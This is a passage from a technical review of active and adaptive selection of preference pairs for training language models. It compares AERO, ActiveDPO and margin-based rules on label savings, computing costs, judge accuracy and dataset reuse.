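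AERO then divides the batch using Otsu's method, which comes from image processing, where it separates dark pixels from light ones. The method tries every way of cutting the sorted scores in two and keeps the cut with the highest value of

(share below) × (share above) × (difference between the two averages)²

If a batch had scores of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the cut would fall between 0.1 and 0.7, and the prompts above it would go to the judge. Since the cut depends only on how scores compare within a batch, some prompts can go to the judge even when the ensemble largely agrees on all of them. In practice, AERO sent between 19% and 66% of each batch to the judge.

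For each of these prompts, AERO picks a random member of the ensemble and takes the answer that member scores highest. It pairs that answer with the one whose reward difference from it varies most across the ensemble. AERO labels the remaining prompts with the ensemble's average prediction, without using any annotation budget.

The vote can mislead when one model writes all the answers. If the two best answers are near-copies, the ensemble may split evenly between them, and the prompt goes to the judge even though the ensemble's members agree on everything important. AERO would probably choose a different pair to label, but the ensemble may already be confident about that pair.

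AERO also aims to avoid uninformative labels. It averages the entropy of the ensemble members' predictions for each pair, which is the term that Houlsby and colleagues subtract as noise, and drops the pair if the average is above 0.6. Using natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.6 corresponds to a winning chance of 29% or 71%. AERO therefore drops a pair if every member gives one response a 60% chance of winning (an average entropy of 0.67), but keeps it if half the members give that response 90% and the other half 10% (0.33).

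Untrained members also predict chances near 50%, because they have seen no data. AERO therefore leaves the filter and the voting off for the first eight batches and labels all 1,024 prompts. Once on, the filter drops many prompts at first, then settles at 5 to 10 per batch.

In tests, the filter made little difference. With it, AERO had a small lead in the second half of training and used about 5.5% fewer pairs. But the labels came from a reward model that always labels a given pair the same way, so no pair was truly ambiguous. The filter may be more useful with human annotators, who disagree with one another and are not always consistent themselves.

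### What AERO saved

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with three other methods. Online DPO sends two random answers for annotation on every prompt. COPO, which they adapted for this test, adds a bonus for unfamiliar answers. SEA uses an ensemble to supply about 30% of the labels, but doesn't use disagreement to choose prompts. The table gives each method's final length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the number of pairwise comparisons it sent for annotation.

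| Method | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.1% | 8.1% | 29.7% |
| Online DPO | 12.9%, 64,000 | 8.8%, 64,000 | 40.5%, 38,400 |
| COPO | 12.5%, 64,000 | 11.1%, 64,000 | 38.9%, 38,400 |
| SEA | 14.2%, 45,300 | 11.5%, 45,300 | 44.4%, 27,300 |
| AERO | 15.3%, 31,500 | 11.7%, 27,300 | 44.4%, 18,300 |

AERO used 51% to 57% fewer labels than online DPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA. Its win rate was clearly higher only on the Qwen model. On the small Llama model, the differences between AERO, SEA and COPO were within the margin of error.

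The 8B results are less certain because Singhal and colleagues ran each method only once at that size. They also tested these models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts. After a correction for length and formatting, AERO scored 17.2%, online DPO 17.7% and the starting model 17.0%. AERO saved labels at 8B, but the large gains on AlpacaEval 2 didn't carry over to Arena-Hard.

In an ablation, Singhal and colleagues tested whether AERO's lead comes from its choice of prompts or only from its free pairs. They sent the same share of prompts to the judge but picked them at random, and left the rest of the method unchanged. In three runs with the small Llama model, AERO had a higher average win rate than the random version at every budget, so choosing prompts by disagreement helped.

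How many prompts to send mattered much less. In another test, they replaced Otsu's method with a fixed share and sent the prompts with the most disagreement. These win rates are against the starting model, with the judge that supplied the labels:

| Share of prompts sent to the judge | Paid labels | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| AERO, about 46% on average | 26,900 to 27,600 | 63.8% to 64.6% |
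| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

Sending 15% worked at least as well as AERO's own threshold, with less than 40% of the labels. Each fixed share had only one run, so the differences in win rate may be chance, but nothing suggests that the extra labels helped. Otsu's method finds a natural break in the scores, which has no connection to how useful a label is. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that it uses more labels than necessary, and defend it as a way to avoid tuning the share for each new model.

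The researchers didn't test random selection at 15%, so we can't tell whether the vote still matters when the ensemble supplies most of the labels. The ensemble's labels aren't especially accurate; the judge agreed with 76.4% of the 6,381 they checked. Label errors at a similar rate did no overall harm in Geng and colleagues' large-over-small data.

### Choosing from all prompts and pairs at once

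*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, chooses which answer pairs to label from a single pool covering many prompts. In each round, the model being trained writes three answers to each of 1,000 random prompts. This gives three pairs per prompt, or 3,000 in total, and ActiveDPO selects 50 of them for labeling. At least 950 prompts therefore get no label, while one prompt could get as many as three.

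The score for a triplet with answers A and B is

√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g), where g = ∇r(A) − ∇r(B)

Here r is the implicit reward from DPO, and the gradient ∇r(A) lists how much a small change in each of the model's weights would change the reward of answer A. V is the sum of g gᵀ over the triplets already chosen. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the list of features, and the score is the same as in the practical version of APO. ActiveDPO's gradients, however, come from the language model itself and change as it trains.

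Suppose V starts as the identity matrix, two triplets have g = (1, 0), and a third has g = (0, 1). All three score 1. After ActiveDPO picks one of the first two, the other's score falls to 0.71, while the third still scores 1. ActiveDPO updates V after every pick, which keeps near-duplicates from filling a batch of 50.

The score comes from a theorem about very wide, fully connected networks. The theorem shows that the error in the estimated reward gap between two answers is at most a multiple of the score, plus a small remainder. Lin and colleagues note that one step of the argument has no general proof for transformers, the kind of network language models use.

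Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. Public reward models served as judges and also scored the trained models' answers to 100 prompts. ActiveDPO generally reached higher average rewards than random selection and two other active methods, but the results are presented only as curves, so the size of the gain and the number of labels saved are hard to state. In one comparison, the methods performed about equally well. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's size, since selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models. That would be a serious limitation, because the largest model tested has only 7 billion parameters.

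One of the two other methods, APO, kept using answers from the starting model, while ActiveDPO used new answers in every round. APO's weaker results may therefore reflect old answers as much as poor selection. The other method, which *Random Is Hard to Beat* also tested, picks prompts with varied answers and then pairs with wide implicit reward margins. It did worse than random selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that choosing wide margins is useful early, when the model is often confidently wrong, but later selects pairs that the model already orders correctly.

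ActiveDPO also scales all gradients to the same magnitude before calculating scores. The paper gives two conflicting reasons for this, first that raw gradients favor short answers and later that they favor long ones. Scaling improved results on question answering but hardly affected them on summarization.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues also supports using the model's own gradients. They trained two copies of Gemma-2B on different examples, then trained each copy on three sets of preference pairs. The set that gave the best win rate for one copy gave the worst for the other, which fits Zhang and colleagues' conclusion about single pairs.

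### Small margins and early labels

An earlier study, *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), examined the choice of pairs and the choice of prompts separately. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, then used it to generate eight answers to each of 20,000 new prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. They ranked these pairs by the size of their implicit reward margin and used a reward model, PairRM, to label the ones they selected.

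Pairs with the smallest margins produced the best models, random pairs came second, and pairs with the largest margins came last. The order was the same in a test that took one random pair per prompt and used the margins to choose which prompts to label. In that test, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the model worse, so labeling every prompt would have meant paying for harmful labels. These results fit those of *Random Is Hard to Beat*, in which the active rule, which selects the pairs with the largest margins, performed poorly.

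Uncertainty about the judge's choice explains little of this. The implicit rewards predicted that choice for 54% to 55% of the small-margin pairs and 61% to 63% of the large-margin ones. A label carries 0.95 bits when the favored response has a 63% chance of being chosen, only slightly less than the 0.99 bits it carries at 55%. The model had moved further from its reference on the large-margin pairs, which may have mattered more.

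Yang and colleagues then divided 30,000 prompts among three rounds of labeling and training. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 according to PairRM and to GPT-4.

| Prompts in each round | PairRM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 10,000 each time | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

They recommend spending more of the budget early, since a better model writes better answers for the later rounds. But the two judges disagree about whether early labeling beats an even split, and the differences, 0.2 and 0.4 points, are smaller than the standard error of about 1.2 points for a 13% win rate on 805 questions. The results give some reason to avoid saving most of the budget for the end, but little reason to prefer early labeling to an even split.

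AERO's records don't show that the need for labels fell over time either. Average vote entropy was 0.44 in the first third of training, 0.51 in the second and 0.49 in the last. Although the ensemble was learning, the language model kept generating new answers on which the ensemble's members disagreed.

The preference for small margins can be consistent with the later evidence for wide gaps, including the chat gains that Melikidze and colleagues got from their two gap rules, because margins and gaps are different quantities. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the model being trained favors one answer, while the gap rules select for a wide difference in the judge's scores. The same pair can have a small margin and a wide gap. Yang and colleagues also drew all eight answers from one model, so their pools probably contained few terrible answers, and they didn't test pairs chosen for a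 wide score gap.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, found that the judge's margin and the model's implicit margin often give the same pair opposite ratings. They combine the two by measuring how far the implicit margin falls short of the judge's. This favors pairs with a large judge margin and a small implicit margin, and training on them worked better than training on pairs selected by either measure alone.

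This doesn't fully settle the matter, because *Less is More* (2025) drops pairs with a small margin by any measure, including the implicit one, while Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the smallest implicit margins. The combined measure also doesn't save labels, because a developer needs the judge's scores to calculate it.

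## Costs that a count of labels leaves out

Adaptive selection needs fewer labels but more computation. The pipeline of Melikidze and colleagues generates 30 responses to every prompt and runs a helper model to choose the two that the judge will score. Whether adaptive selection saves money depends on how much a label costs relative to a response.

### The break-even price of a label

Let g be the cost of generating one response, a the cost of scoring one, and s the cost of selecting a pair. Suppose that 10,000 adaptively selected pairs train a chat model as well as 60,000 pairs from a fixed rule, in line with the one-sixth result. The costs are then:

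| Rule | Pairs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback rule | 60,000 | 240,000g + 240,000a |
| Random pair | 60,000 | 120,000g + 120,000a |
| Adaptive, 30 candidates | 10,000 | 300,000g + 20,000a + 10,000s |

Adaptive selection needs the fewest scores and the most responses. It costs less than the UltraFeedback rule when 220,000a is more than 60,000g + 10,000s, which means that

a > 0.27g + 0.05s

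It costs less than random pairing only when

a > 1.8g + 0.1s

Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating all 1.8 million responses to the UltraFeedback prompts took 600 GPU hours, scoring them took another 600, and running the selection loop took 32. That is about 1.2 seconds of GPU time to generate (g) or score (a) a response and 1.9 seconds to select a pair (s). Since s is 1.6g, adaptive selection uses less GPU time than the UltraFeedback rule if a exceeds 0.35g, and less than random pairing if a exceeds 1.96g. Here a equals g, so only the first condition is met. The totals are 158 GPU hours for the UltraFeedback rule, 110 for adaptive selection and 79 for random pairing.

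The comparison with random pairing is close enough for the assumptions to matter. Adaptive selection would take as many GPU hours as random pairing if it needed about 7,100 pairs, but only 55 GPU hours if 5,000 were enough. The comparison also depends on the judge's speed. Melikidze and colleagues had the judge give a score without reasoning first, which made it about 15 times as fast. With a reasoning judge, random pairing would take about 631 GPU hours and adaptive selection 203.

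For reward models, the calculation is much less favorable to adaptive selection, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the fixed rules. That means generating 1.2 million responses. Adaptive selection would beat random pairing only if scoring a response cost at least about 29 times as much as generating one.

Human labels cost more than the break-even price. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) put the cost of a human judgment at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At an assumed $3 per GPU hour, the break-even price for a chat model is about 0.4 cents per pair. Adaptive selection would save 50,000 comparisons, worth $5,000 to $35,000, for about $200 of extra computing. For a reward model, it would save $2,000 to $14,000 and add about $1,100 in computing. Adaptive selection would also save time. The annotators in that project, fewer than 20 people, produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgments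 a week, so they would need three to five weeks for 10,000 pairs and 20 to 30 weeks for 60,000.

Some model labels also cost more than 0.4 cents. In a budgeting example, Liu and colleagues assume 5 cents for a label from language models that first see similar pairs labeled by people. These label costs don't apply to the large-over-small rule, which costs only 120,000g for 60,000 pairs.

Generating fewer candidates would lower the break-even price. The pool of the five largest and five smallest models kept most of the chat gain with a third of the responses. It would save less than two-thirds of the generation cost, though, because the five largest models are the most expensive to run and hold about 72% of the full pool's parameters. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that future work could predict which models are worth sampling before generating any responses.

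### A twentyfold overhead

*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports a much larger overhead for its active rule. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, one cycle took 8.95 seconds with random pairing and 180.93 seconds with active selection, or 20.2 times as long. A cycle includes generating the candidates, scoring them, selecting the pairs and training the model on the new labels, so the ratio doesn't measure selection alone. The paper doesn't report how long each step took.

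It also makes the extra cost look larger than it is. The training settings suggest that a cycle covers 64 pairs. If so, active selection adds about 2.7 seconds of GPU time per pair, and a run with 10,000 pairs takes nearly 8 hours instead of 23 minutes. That extra time isn't worth spending on a rule that did no better than random pairing. But at the same assumed price of $3 an hour, 2.7 seconds costs about a fifth of a cent. If a person charged 10 cents to label each pair, a selection rule would pay for itself by saving a little over 2% of the labels.

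### The labels behind the helper

The adaptive pipeline starts with an empty dataset, but its helper's backbone is one of Liu and colleagues' reward models. They trained it on 26 million preference pairs, selected from 40 million that other projects had published. That is 2,600 earlier pairs for each of the 10,000 in the break-even calculation.

People made only a small share of those judgments. The annotators would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 judgments at 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, still about ten times as many as the adaptive project pays for. Language models labeled more pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. Reward models and language models then filtered tens of millions more without human help.

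Part of this process was itself adaptive. Over eight rounds, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model, tested it on human-verified pairs, and searched for unlabeled pairs similar to the ones it had trouble with. If it predicted the wrong winner, they retrieved eight similar pairs. If it gave the right winner a probability p above 0.5, they retrieved

8 × (1 − p), rounded up

so a pair predicted correctly at 60% brought in four new pairs, and one at 95% brought in one.

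The finished model is free to download, so an English chat project doesn't have to pay for these labels again. The model may be much less useful to other projects, because over 95% of the labeled pairs are in English and 73% are information requests or coding. A project that pays lawyers to compare documents, or one that works in Indonesian, has the strongest reason to save labels but would probably get the least help from this backbone. That matters because good uncertainty estimates depend heavily on the starting model, as *RewardUQ* found. Melikidze and colleagues did not report how their pipeline performs with a backbone that has no preference training.

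The backbone may also have had an advantage in predicting this judge. Liu and colleagues list Qwen3-235B, the judge in the later experiments, among the models that labeled pairs in the final stage of their project. The helper would not have this advantage with a human judge.

### The price of tuning

The published results also depend on settings that a new project would have to find or copy. For each adaptive rule, Melikidze and colleagues tried the 12 combinations of two interval widths, three decay rates for the penalty on the heads, and two limits on how much earlier data the heads train on.

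Trying a combination required no extra labels, because the judge had already scored every response. A project without those scores would have to label each new pair that a combination selected. Testing all 12 combinations with 10,000 pairs each would take up to 240,000 scored responses, as many as the UltraFeedback rule needs for 60,000 pairs. The real number would be lower because different combinations often select the same responses. A project could also test them on a small pilot, but early results may not predict which combination does best on the full set.

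A developer can skip tuning by copying the published settings, but the best settings vary with the purpose of the dataset. For DRTS, the best decay factor was 0.999 for chat and 0.9 for reward modeling. For DeltaUCB, all three settings differed between the two uses. A developer who wants to train both kinds of model therefore has to label two datasets or accept settings that were not the best for one of them. In a language or profession without established benchmarks, someone would have to write the tests before tuning could begin.

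### When the judge is wrong

A count of labels doesn't measure their quality. The judge that Melikidze and colleagues used agreed with UltraFeedback's original labels on 76.7% of 60,829 pairs. GPT-4 supplied those labels in 2023, so some of the disagreements may be due to GPT-4's mistakes.

They compared four ways of getting scores from the judge and chose the one with the highest agreement, but their measure counts a tie as a disagreement. The last column below shows what agreement would be if a coin toss decided each tie.

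| How the judge scores | Agreement | Ties | Agreement with ties decided by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the digits (chosen) | 76.7% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Single digit | 75.4% | 14.7% | 82.7% |
| Weighted average, after reasoning | 73.5% | 11.3% | 79.2% |
| Single digit, after reasoning | 73.4% | 12.1% | 79.4% |

On this basis, the chosen method, the weighted average, comes last, but it did better on other tests. It scored 74.4% on RewardBench 2, against 69.8% for the single most likely digit, and agreed with people on 62.7% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, against 60.4%. Ties may have lowered the single-digit scores on these tests too. The evidence that the weighted average saves time compared with reasoning is much clearer than the evidence that it gives more accurate labels.

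Liu and colleagues measured how often different kinds of annotator matched their verified human labels, separately for pairs with an objective answer and for matters of taste:

| Annotator | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by similar human-labeled pairs | 93% | 84% |

The test is partly circular, since people used search engines and language models to produce the verified labels. Still, the differences are large enough to change how much a label is worth. If errors are random, a label that is right 75% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information about the true winner, and one that is right 93% of the time carries 0.63. A project would need more than three of the cheaper labels to get as much information as one of the better ones.

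The better labels also produced better reward models. Liu and colleagues added 12 million unverified pairs to their training data and saw no improvement over their initial model. In a smaller test, filtering new pairs with language models raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Geng and colleagues saw no such gain from correcting labels, perhaps because they paired responses from models of different sizes, which kept the overall direction of improvement clear even when some labels were wrong. A reward model's training data may have no such direction if it comes from many unrelated sources.

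Benchmark scores don't reliably identify the best judge, either. Another Skywork reward model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on RewardBench 2, well above Qwen3-235B's 74.4%. Yet when Melikidze and colleagues used its scores as labels in early experiments, the trained chat models became significantly worse. They give no figures and don't explain why. A high score on RewardBench 2 may be a poor guide to how well a model ranks several good answers. To choose a judge by results, a project would have to label a dataset with each candidate and train a model on those labels.

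### Why extreme scores attract mistakes

Rules that select the highest and lowest scores also tend to select the judge's largest errors. Suppose the judge mistakenly gives a top score to 1 response in 100. Random pairing scores two responses, so about 2% of its pairs contain such a mistake. With 30 candidates, there is a 26% chance that at least one has a mistaken top score, and with 200 the chance is 87%. The best-against-worst rule will choose that response unless another scores as high.

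Smaller errors add up in the same way. If the judge's errors are normally distributed and vary as much as quality does, half of the top-scoring response's lead over the average comes from those errors.

DRTS and DeltaUCB are less exposed to random mistakes. Their helper picks the two responses before the judge scores them, so the judge is no more likely to misjudge these two than any others. If the helper overrates a response, the judge can still mark it as rejected, unless the judge makes the same mistake. The helper learns from the judge's labels, so if the judge overrates long answers, the helper can learn to pick them, and the judge will then label them as better.

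Experiments only partly support the idea that extreme scores are unreliable. Xiao and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring answers made poor rejected responses, but that higher-scoring chosen responses improved the results when the rejected responses were better selected. If misjudged extremes were the main problem, the highest-scoring answers should have hurt the results too. However, the reward model that scored the answers may reward some of the same traits as the benchmark's judge, which would hide mistakes at the top of the range.

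The clearest example of harm from a judge's mistake is the Beaver judge's preference for empty answers in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Repeated training against the judge exposed the mistake, and neither selection method chose pairs for high scores.

### Using the data again

Preference datasets often outlast the models they were collected for, so saving on labels with a dataset that suits only one model may cost more in the end. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) tested this kind of reuse on text classification and sequence tagging, in which a model labels each word of a text. When one model selected the training examples and a different model was trained on them, the second model often did worse than it would have with a random sample of the same size.

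A later study, *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023), is more encouraging. It found that data generally transfers reasonably well between transformers, the type of model that includes today's language models, although on most datasets transfer worked for some combinations and failed for others. Data transferred better when the two models would have selected examples in a similar order. Neither study used preference pairs.

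The experiments of Melikidze and colleagues already involve some transfer, because a helper built on a Qwen model selected the pairs used to train a Llama model. But every chat model and reward model in that study started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so we don't know how well the data would work for a larger or newer one.

Whether a selection rule transfers to another model probably depends on what it measures. A wide quality gap is a property of the two responses, so it should remain when the model changes, but a small implicit reward margin depends on the model used to compute it and may not carry over.

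Leaving candidates unlabeled also limits later use of the dataset. An adaptive project ends with scores for 2 of the 30 responses to each prompt. If its developers later want a different kind of pair, they usually have to buy new labels. The best-against-worst rule leaves all 30 responses scored, so anyone can build new pairs without buying more. Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules this way. Running one adaptive rule with all 12 combinations of its settings on the full set of prompts could require up to 1.46 million scores, about 80% of the number needed to score every response once.
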